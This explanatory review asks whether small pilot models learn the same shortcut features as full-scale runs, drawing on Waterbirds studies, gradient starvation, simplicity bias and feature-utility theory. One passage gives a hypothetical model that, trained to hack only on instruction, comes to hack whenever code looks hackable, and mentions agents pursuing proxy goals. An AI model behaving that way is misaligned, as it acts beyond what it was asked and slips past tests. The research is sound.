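# Do small or briefly trained models learn the same shortcut features as large models?

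## What would it mean for two models to learn the same shortcut?

A neural network that classifies photographs or text learns by adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels on a set of training examples. Often it could use any of several properties of the examples to reach the right answers, and the labels don't determine which one it uses. A shortcut feature (or spurious feature) is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably outside it. A core feature is the cue the designers want the network to use, which stays valid when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of shortcut learning from across the field. In one, image classifiers recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. In another, a pneumonia detector picked up a metal token that marked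 X-rays from a particular hospital, so it could guess the diagnosis from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

Much of the research on shortcuts uses an artificial dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A conflict case is a test image on which the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers.

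With a small classifier, a developer who finds a shortcut can change the data and train again. Retraining a large model takes far more time and hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer may therefore want to run a pilot, a smaller or shorter training run used to predict what the full run will do. Known fixes also tend to require that someone has already identified the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues' method trains the network on whichever group of images currently has the highest error, so every training image needs a group label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observe in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that virtually all competing methods use such labels, at least to tune their settings.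 A pilot could show the developer which labels to collect, provided that it learns the same shortcuts as the full run.

### Two classifiers with one average

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 1,000 training images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and in 95% of them the background matches the bird. A test set of another 1,000 images has the same make-up, with 950 matching images and 50 conflict cases. Two classifiers, A and B, trained on the same images, give these results:

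| Group | Test images | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 470 (98.9%) | 452 (95.2%) |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 470 (98.9%) | 453 (95.4%) |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 3 (12%) | 22 (88%) |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 7 (28%) | 23 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

Both classifiers have an average accuracy of 95%, as would a rule that used only the background. On the conflict cases, though, A gets 10 of 50 right and B gets 45. Because there are only two labels, every wrong answer on a conflict case matches the background, so A's answer matched the background on 40 of the 50. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is 12% for A and 88% for B. For both classifiers, that subgroup is waterbirds on land.

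Real networks show the same gap. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds. On new images, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Accuracy on small groups is noisy. In the invented test set, for example, a single photograph changes a conflict group's accuracy by four percentage points. To reduce this noise, Sagawa and colleagues split the birds in their test set evenly between the two backgrounds, then weighted the groups by their training proportions to calculate the average.

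Average accuracy on an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, cannot show which rule a model learned when several rules fit that data. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with drawings of stars and moons in which the stars always sit in two corners and the moons in the other two. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, and all three rules pass the ordinary test. Only pictures that broke the pattern revealed that their simple network had learned position. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the training sequences of brackets fit two rules equally well, one requiring that the brackets nest properly and the other that there be as many closing as opening ones. A network's score, from 0% to 100%, on sequences where the rules disagree shows which one it adopted.

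Conflicts can also yield a direct measure of reliance. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, compare pairs of inputs. For each pair they compute

S = (1 if the model gives both the same answer, otherwise 0) − (1 if the true labels are the same, otherwise 0)

and average it over two sets. One set holds pairs with the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, the other holds pairs with the same background and different kinds of bird. The shortcut bias is half the difference, the second average minus the first. A network that follows only the background averages −1 on the first set and +1 on the second, which makes a bias of 1. A network that follows only the bird averages 0 on both, a bias of 0. Their definition ties a shortcut to a particular model, so the background could count as a shortcut for the pilot and not for the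 full run. In the more usual sense the shortcut is a property of the data, and models differ in how far they take it.

### Representing, ranking, relying

Suppose a pilot and a full run both learn to classify the birds. At a minimum, both might represent the background, meaning that an observer can read it from each network's internal activity. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether networks represent a feature by freezing a network and fitting a linear classifier, known as a probe, to predict the feature from one layer's activity. This test is easy to pass, since with pictures of coloured, textured shapes, their probes recovered colour, shape and texture well above chance even from untrained networks.

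It would be more informative if both models ranked the shortcut above the same rivals. When Hermann and Lampinen trained two quite different image networks on pairs of equally predictive features, both networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, judging by how well a probe could recover each feature after training. The write-up *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* instead ranks features by which one a model follows when they conflict. For example, a language model that had learned to separate Spanish code from English prose was tested on English code and Spanish prose, and it sorted them by language. Similar tests among 37 features gave each feature a strength score, much like a chess player's Elo rating, and the gap between two scores predicts which feature the model will follow. But the ranking depended on the type of classifier. Rankings from linear probes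 on the model's activity and from retraining the whole model had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Any claim that two models rank features alike therefore needs to include the method used to rank them.

In the strictest sense, two models learn the same shortcut if they rely on it to the same degree, so that changing the background changes their answers equally often. Two models can rank the features in the same order without meeting this standard. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 was right on 60% of its worst group, so even there it followed the bird more often than the background. A network that scored 95% on that group would rank the two features in the same order but rely on the background far less.

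A model can also represent a feature without relying on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed this in BERT, an early language model, by erasing one kind of information at a time from its internal activity and measuring the effect on its word predictions. A probe could locate the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse (94.0% correct before, 94.2% after). Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while erasing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. There was no detectable relation between how well a probe recovered a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

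Two models can represent the same features but differ in which ones they rely on, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed with a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. After ordinary training, its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. They then refitted only the last layer, which weighs the features computed by the earlier layers and turns them into a decision, on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. Because the earlier layers were unchanged, probing them would give the same results before and after the refit.

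A companion test supports this reading. A similar network scored 73.8% on its worst group with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% when plain grey replaced them, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the second, but the usual backgrounds were overriding what it had learned. These networks started from weights already trained on a large photograph collection, which may have supplied some of the bird features. That objection is weak, because results were similar on other data without this pretraining, except when a simple handwritten digit predicted the label perfectly and the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck. In that case, the core feature was no longer easy to recover.

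Which meaning matters to a developer depends on what the pilot model is for. If the developer wants a list of cues to investigate, the pilot only has to represent the cues that the full run will represent. If the developer wants to decide which cue to tackle first, the cues must also rank in the same order in both models. Deciding how many counterexamples to buy requires that both models rely on the cue to a similar degree.

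### Ways for a pilot to be smaller

A pilot can have fewer parameters because it has fewer units in each layer (less width) or fewer layers (less depth). It can also keep the full architecture but train on less data, or for fewer steps on the same data. It can also skip pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large and varied set of examples. Fine-tuning is the shorter stage that follows, which uses a specific dataset to fit the model to a particular task.

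These reductions may not have the same effect. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied width, depth and starting weights separately. On Waterbirds, extra size helped the pretrained networks but made little difference to the others. Training length alone can also matter a great deal. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the ordinary training of their ResNet-50 after a few passes through the data, its average accuracy was still 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Full training with the same architecture and images gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

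A model's architecture, as well as its size, can affect which shortcuts it is able to learn. The star-and-moon network could use position because each of its units receives the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken that shortcut. A developer who ran a pilot with one architecture and scaled up the other would be comparing architectures as well as sizes.

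Two runs can also disagree when the models are the same size. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on conflict cases that swap subject and object, which a model that only checks for shared words gets wrong. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. One pilot and one full run could differ this widely by chance, so evidence that scale changes a shortcut has to show a difference larger than the spread between seeds.

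### False alarms and misses

A pilot can show a shortcut that the fully trained model will not use. Li and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit itself became dominant only later. A pilot that stopped early would make colour look like a serious problem. The developer might then pay for new data to fix a problem that further training would have reduced, and the fix itself can lower accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of their network, its average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background predicts the label in most of those pictures.

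The opposite error is to miss a shortcut that the full run will use. This is harder to notice because the pilot's results look clean. The pilot may be unable to represent the cue. If every waterbird photograph carried the name of a coastal reserve in small print, a network too weak to read the print could not use it, but a stronger one could. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a model can use a property only if it can be extracted from the model's internal activity, though the model may not use every property that can be extracted. A reliable finding that the cue is absent therefore shows that the pilot does not use it, but not whether the full run will. Alternatively, the pilot may represent the cue but give it little weight. A probe could then at least identify the cue as a possible shortcut, while a test of the pilot's behaviour would miss it.

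Misses matter most where nobody has thought to build test cases in which the shortcut and the intended feature conflict. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives a hypothetical example. Developers train a model to hack when instructed, but the instruction appears only in cybersecurity exercises, so the model may learn to hack whenever the code looks hackable. If the pilot model hacks only when instructed and the model from the full run hacks even without the instruction, both will pass a test that always includes it. In agents that learn from reward, the counterpart of a shortcut is a proxy goal, which earned reward in training and which the agent pursues in place of the intended goal.

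## Why might size change which features a network uses?

Whether a network uses a feature depends partly on two properties, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input and use it. In the paper's experiments, a shortcut is more available than the core feature but usually less predictive. A larger network might give availability more or less weight than a smaller one does, or it might have room for features that a smaller one leaves out.

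### Predictivity against availability

Hermann and colleagues generated their own data to vary the two properties separately. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The core number's sign matches the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut number's sign matches it at most that often. The network doesn't receive these numbers directly. The researchers multiply each one by an availability factor and spread it along its own random direction across 100 input values, so a feature with a larger factor accounts for more of the variation in the input.

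They then tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers, many of them conflict cases. A network's reliance score is how closely its answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. Even the best possible statistical classifier relies partly on the shortcut, so they subtracted that classifier's score from the network's. The difference is the shortcut bias, which is zero when a network uses the shortcut exactly as much as its predictivity warrants.

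Linear networks, whose output is only a weighted sum of the inputs, were nearly unbiased. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, whether the units were ReLU (which turn negative values into zero) or tanh (which compress large values). Nonlinear networks even favoured the shortcut over a more predictive core feature when the shortcut was available enough. In one setting, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the availability of the core feature, the bias grew as the researchers added layers and kept the data the same. They also varied width, but the trend they report is for depth. A pilot with fewer layers than the full run might therefore understate how much the full run will rely on a shortcut.

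Their mathematical analysis finds the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks. Let *a* be a feature's availability, and let μ be a number that rises with its predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their availability, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever has the larger product *a*μ. For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so a ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once it is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other. The proof relies on several approximations and applies to networks so wide that extra width no longer matters. It can explain why nonlinear networks have a shortcut bias, but not how that bias changes with width.

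In images, a feature's availability depends partly on how much of the picture it fills. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even if it was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, accuracy on conflict cases rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey, although none of these changes alters how well the background predicts the label.

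### Simple features and the competition for the gradient

Some features are more available because the rule for using them is simpler. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a rule's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between the two classes. In one dataset, a single cut along one input separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other informative inputs separated them perfectly but needed six cuts, because the classes alternated in seven bands.

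In experiments by Shah and colleagues, extra width did not change which feature the networks used. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, all of which scored 94% to 95% on new data. Scrambling the simple input reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, while scrambling all the banded inputs made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple input before training, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. In a related dataset, networks with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple input and ignored 249 complex ones.

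The bias also appeared in standard image networks. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, the kind of image in which Kirichenko and colleagues found the vehicle hard to recover. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, a method based on a network's dominant components can find networks that use the vehicle. The earlier failures therefore resulted from how those networks were trained, since a network can learn to use the vehicle in these images.

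One reason a simple feature can exclude others is that it uses up the training signal. A network learns by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to its weights would most reduce its error. With the usual loss for a two-way classifier, each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 for an example at 50% and 0.01 for one at 99%. If a network trained on Waterbirds learns the background first, most of the images where the background matches the bird soon contribute very little, even though the network could still learn from the birds in them. Only the 240 images where the background and bird conflict, out of 4,795 training images, still contribute strongly to learning the bird.

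*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and defines it. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks. It also shows the effect in a network of 500 hidden units trained on points on a plane. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network ignored their vertical position, and longer training did not help. Since 500 units are more than enough to represent two coordinates, the network ignored vertical position because of a lack of gradient rather than a lack of units.

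### Which features fit in a narrow network

In other cases, a network has too few units. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified network for which they can calculate exactly which features it keeps at each width. Its training data mix several tasks, and task *k* appears with frequency π<sub>k</sub>. In each task, the network has to reproduce a list of features of the input. The strength of the *j*-th feature, λ<sub>k,j</sub>, is how much it contributes to the variation in the correct answer. All features are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so learning one doesn't help the network learn another. The tasks share a single layer of *N* units, and each has its own readout from that layer.

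The calculation starts with the shared layer held fixed. The best readout for a task reproduces every feature that the layer has kept, so the error on that task is the total strength of the missing features. The training loss weights each task's error by how often the task appears. Leaving out feature *j* of task *k* therefore adds this amount to the loss:

u<sub>k,j</sub> = π<sub>k</sub> × λ<sub>k,j</sub>

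Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. A layer of *N* units has room for *N* orthogonal features, so the loss is lowest when the layer keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. A standard theorem about matrices shows that holding blends of features instead would not lower the loss further.

For example, suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare task makes up 15%. In both tasks, the features have strengths 1/*j*², or 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The table lists the features in the order a widening layer would add them, with the share of each task's total strength that the layer captures after each addition.

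| Width | Feature added | Utility | Common task captured | Rare task captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.85 | 61% | 0% |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.2125 | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | Rare task, first | 0.15 | 76% | 61% |
| 4 | Common task, third | 0.094 | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.053 | 87% | 61% |
| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.0375 | 87% | 76% |

When trained on a mixture of a common task and a rare one, a network of width 2 learns none of the rare task's features, while a network of width 3 learns the first and most important one. The narrower network would learn the first two features if it trained on the rare task alone, so it is large enough to represent the one it misses. In the mixture, it lowers the loss more by using its second unit for the common task.

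The order depends on a task's complexity as well as its frequency. In this model, a complex task is one whose strengths fall slowly, so it needs many features. Some of its later features can have higher utility than those of a simpler and more common task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the errors matched the predictions whether or not the tasks were equally complex. When they extended runs from 100,000 steps to a million, networks that had been too narrow to fit some of the tasks still had not learned them.

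### How a small network loses a rare feature

A small network learns a little about the rare task from each rare example, but training on the common task then erases that progress. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with one unit and two tasks that each need a single feature. The unit's weights point at an angle θ from the common task's feature and 90° − θ from the rare task's. Each common example reduces θ by about η sin(2θ), where η is the training step size, and each rare example increases it by the same amount. Because common examples are more frequent, θ tends to shrink towards zero.

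When θ is small, a run of *G* common examples multiplies it by about e<sup>−2ηG</sup>. With a step size of η = 0.01, 50 common examples leave 37% of the progress on the rare task, and 200 leave less than 2%. Unless the next rare example comes soon, the unit has to start learning the rare task again.

A wider network escapes this cycle because the common task changes the weights only through the part the network has not yet learned. Once enough units hold the common task's features, this effect is too weak to disrupt the other units. A rare feature survives exactly when its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature it would have to displace. In the example above, the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.15. At width 2, it is lost because it would have to displace a common feature with a utility of 0.2125. At width 3, it survives because the common feature it would have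 to displace has a utility of only 0.094.

To test whether forgetting was the cause, the researchers withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then inserted many examples of it at once. They varied only the length of this gap and kept the task's overall frequency the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the rare task after each insertion but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for later insertions to add to it. Longer gaps hurt learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

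### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of openly documented language models. They trained five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary pretraining text. The models differed mainly in width, although the smallest also had half as many layers as the others. The researchers inserted short sequences from two invented tasks into the text. For these tasks, they assigned each of 100 random tokens a different hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to predict whether the first of two tokens had a smaller number than the second. In the other, it had to add the two numbers, starting again from zero after 99.

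The inserted sequences appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task never appeared in training, so the researchers could distinguish learning the rule from memorising answers. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and they also did well on the unseen examples.

Comparing models at equal general ability is more informative for predicting a full run from a pilot. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes were about equally good at it at a given level of skill on ordinary text. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models kept up with the larger ones for a while and then stopped improving, each at its own level. A small model was therefore a good guide to how a larger one would learn the task when it was frequent, but not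 when it was rare.

The gradients also fit the interference explanation. Huang and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task and measured how closely the direction in which ordinary text pushed them matched the direction the task used. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the average was 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from batch to batch, and almost exactly zero for the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text thus kept interfering with the task in the small model but hardly at all in the larger one. However, the tasks were artificial, and the researchers did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long on their data.

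### What follows for a pilot's shortcuts

Huang and colleagues did not study shortcuts, so applying their result to shortcuts is an inference. Their simplified network represents features from the top of the same list at every width, so a narrow version's features are always a subset of a wider one's. If real models behave similarly, and the pilot and full run train on the same mix of data, the full run should represent every feature that the pilot does, including any shortcut found in the pilot.

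The extra features in the full run could be core features or shortcuts. Utility measures only how much a feature reduces the training loss, and a shortcut can reduce it as much as a core feature can. A larger bird classifier might start using the beak shape of a rare species, or a shortcut that the pilot missed, such as the printed name of a coastal reserve.

Theory gives some reason to expect a large network trained briefly to behave like a small one. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that the solutions of a narrow network reappear inside a wider one as points where learning can stall. Under suitable conditions, a wide network first settles near a solution that needs only one unit, then near one that needs two, so early in training it behaves like a narrow network. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer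 Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that the early features of two-layer networks cluster around a few directions that do not depend on the number of hidden units. The proof assumes small starting weights, and Zhang and colleagues note that other starting weights can produce smooth learning without stages. Experiments are needed to test whether practical networks of different widths learn the same features during training.

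The rule of one feature per unit also doesn't hold literally for language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that they represent many more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features overlap. A small language model may therefore still represent a low-utility feature, but faintly and mixed with others.

### Why the theorem does not settle reliance

Even if the pilot's features are a subset of the full run's, the two models may rely on different ones. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the features belong to separate tasks with separate answers, so keeping one never makes another less useful. But a shortcut and a core feature predict the same label. Once a network can recognise the bird, the background adds little, and the reverse is nearly true. Because the value of each feature depends on whether the network has already learned the other, no fixed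 ranking of features can predict which one it will use.

The theorem also concerns linear regression, in which the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in networks of this kind. The theorem leaves out the nonlinear units that produced the bias in their experiments, and it uses squared error instead of the classification loss that leads to gradient starvation. Its features are orthogonal, whereas a shortcut is by definition correlated with the core feature in the training data. Adding units can relieve a shortage of units, but Shah and colleagues' results with wider networks show that this does not necessarily help a network learn a complex feature when a simple one predicts the same label.

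*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) studies features that compete for one label, but it varies the amount of data rather than the size of the network. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus extra bits for every label that the rule predicts imperfectly. The first part is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples, so with enough data a complex but accurate rule gives a shorter description than a simple, less accurate one.

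More data could first remove one shortcut and later introduce a subtler one. As an invented example, suppose that a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits on each label, while a bird rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The bird rule needs fewer bits in total after 4,500 examples, when its saving of 0.2 bits per example has made up for the extra 900 bits in its description. Now add a rule that recognises which photographer took each picture and uses that person's habits to predict the label. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe and wastes none, it needs fewer bits in total than the bird rule after 90,000 examples.

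Marty and colleagues found both kinds of switch in networks trained on handwritten digits. In one experiment, more data moved the networks from the digit's colour, a simple shortcut, to its shape, the core feature. In another, more data moved them from the shape to small watermarks, which were highly predictive but took many examples to learn. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations. The networks switched gradually, but they came to depend less on the earlier feature, so a pilot may rely on features that the full run does not. Extra parameters might have a different effect, since a large classifier can keep following a shortcut and memorise the training examples that contradict it.

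## Does enlarging a classifier make it rely more or less on a known shortcut?

Researchers can test this by training classifiers of several sizes on the same data and comparing how often each one fails on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger models failed more often on such examples. Pham and colleagues (2021) found that larger models failed equally often or less. Both groups used the Waterbirds dataset, but they trained their models differently, which explains most of the difference in their results.

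### Larger models when rare groups count for more

In the 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues gave the four groups of images equal influence on training by dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the training set. A waterbird on land therefore counted about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. This reweighting is meant to stop a model from doing well on average while doing badly on the exceptions.

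To vary the model's size, they passed every Waterbirds image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and multiplied its output by a random matrix. They set negative values to zero and fitted a classifier to the resulting numbers, known as random features. The smallest model had one random feature and the largest had 10,000.

A model with 90 random features had the lowest error on the worst group, misclassifying 26.6% of that group's new images and 17.7% of its training images. Models large enough to label every training image correctly, which the paper calls overparameterised, misclassified at least 42.4% of the group's new images. Yet average error fell as the models grew.

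The same thing happened on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The researchers increased the layer width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96 units. Worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to more than 60% in networks that fitted every training image.

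### Memorising the exceptions

Reweighting works on a small model because the model cannot fit the exceptions individually. If it relied on the background, it would misclassify most waterbirds on land, and those errors would dominate the loss because of their extra weight. A large model can fit every training image whichever rule it uses. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training then favours the rule that leaves the fewest images to memorise.

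In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 images to memorise. If a rule based on the bird misjudged 10% of the images because some birds are hard to identify, it would leave about 480, so the background rule would need less memorising. If the bird rule misjudged only 2%, it would leave 96 images and need less memorising than the background rule.

The paper proves a version of this for a linear classifier. Each example has one number for the core feature, one for the shortcut and a long list of noise values that no other example shares. The classifier can memorise an example by giving weight to its noise. When the list is long enough, training converges on the smallest weights (by their sum of squares) that classify every example correctly with a fixed margin. Let *n* be the number of examples, *m* the number of exceptions to the shortcut and σ² the strength of the noise. For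 some constants *a*, *b* and *c*, the sums of squares satisfy:

using only the shortcut: at most *a* + *bm*/σ²

using only the core feature: at least *cn*/σ²

Because the core feature is noisy, a classifier that relies on it must memorise a fixed fraction of all training examples, so the amount it memorises grows with the whole training set. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, relying on the shortcut takes smaller weights. Reweighting the groups doesn't change this, since a large classifier of this kind converges on the same solution with or without the group weights.

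The theorem applies only when at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the shortcut and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. A sufficiently large classifier then misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group, while one with no noise values to memorise can misclassify less than a quarter. Waterbirds is far less lopsided, so the simulations are a better guide. With 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which followed the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models levelled off at around 55%. But larger models did better when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. Small models did better only if the shortcut was at least as informative as the core feature.

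Sagawa and colleagues also tried discarding images at random until all four groups were the same size as the smallest. This left 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. They argue that this should help large models because it removes most of the images that a model relying on the core feature would have to memorise. After this reduction, larger models had lower worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set got 15.1% of its worst group wrong, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, which was small and trained on all the data.

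### Ordinary training at different sizes

Pham and colleagues trained their models to minimise average loss, without group labels or extra weight for rare groups. They varied depth by comparing ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and several sizes of VGG, an older image network. They varied width separately, using thinner versions of ResNet-18 and of MobileNet, a network designed for phones. They also trained BERT models of different widths and depths on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The shortcut in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which often accompanies a contradiction.

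The researchers tested ResNet and BERT both with and without pretraining. They trained each model until its accuracy on the training set was at or near 100%, averaged the errors over the last ten passes through the data, and repeated the runs after reshuffling the images between training and test sets. Within each series, models of every size had the same learning rate and other settings.

On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18, though it is unclear from the paper whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on MultiNLI's worst group. Models trained from scratch did about equally well at every size on both datasets.

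On CelebA, size made no clear difference to shortcut reliance, even in pretrained networks, whether the task was recognising blond hair or recognising lipstick, where earrings were the shortcut. Pham and colleagues do not explain this result, but it shows at least that pretraining and extra size don't reduce reliance on every shortcut.

A pretrained ResNet-152 differs from a pretrained ResNet-18 both in its number of layers and in what it learned during pretraining, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. But because larger networks did no better when trained from scratch, the extra layers alone probably do not explain the improvement on Waterbirds.

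### Why the two results are compatible

Sagawa and colleagues also trained their models without reweighting, and their results agree with those of Pham and colleagues. Worst-group error was high at every size, about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA. Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment with ordinary training and again found that increasing model size did no harm. Worst-group error on Waterbirds fell at first as size increased, then stayed at around 50%.

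In these experiments, enlarging the model therefore cancelled most of the benefit that reweighting gave small models. On Waterbirds, the best large model with reweighting had a worst-group error of 42.4%, close to the 44% from ordinary training. Enlarging the model did not make it much more reliant on the background than it would have been without reweighting.

Regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, matters for the same reason. A strong penalty can prevent even a large model from fitting every image, so the group weights keep their effect. It greatly reduced worst-group error in Sagawa and colleagues' large reweighted models. Larger models then did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, although a small network was still best on CelebA. The same penalty brought no improvement under ordinary training, which uses no group weights.

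Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a mathematical reason to expect a flat trend under ordinary training. They prove that a very wide random-feature model makes nearly the same predictions as a plain linear model with a penalty on its weights. The strength of that penalty is

λ<sub>eff</sub> = (*D*/μ₁²) × (μ̃²/*n* + λ/*p*)

Here *D* is the number of input values, *n* the number of training examples, *p* the number of random features and λ any penalty the developer adds. The numbers μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the model's units. Without a penalty, λ is zero and *p* disappears from the formula. Once the model has many more random features than training examples, adding more does not change how much it relies on the shortcut.

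The remaining term does not vanish, so the wide model behaves as if it had a penalty even when the developer sets none. In the linear model, a penalty creates reliance on the shortcut by discouraging the large weights needed to separate the two features completely. At the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test error, reliance is still rising as the penalty grows. More examples shrink the effective penalty, so adding data can reduce reliance even when adding width cannot, at least in this simplified model, whose random features never change during training.

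In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove that enlarging a random-feature model under ordinary training always improves its predictions for the smaller of two groups. But the result is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the two groups have the same kinds of input and differ only in the rule that links input to answer, so no background or other visible cue competes with a core feature.

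### Balancing the classes

Class balancing is a middle option between ordinary training and full reweighting. It requires only the class labels (waterbird or landbird) and no knowledge of the shortcut. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested how class balancing interacts with model size by fine-tuning pretrained image networks with 3.4 million to 88 million parameters and BERT models with 4.4 million to 109 million.

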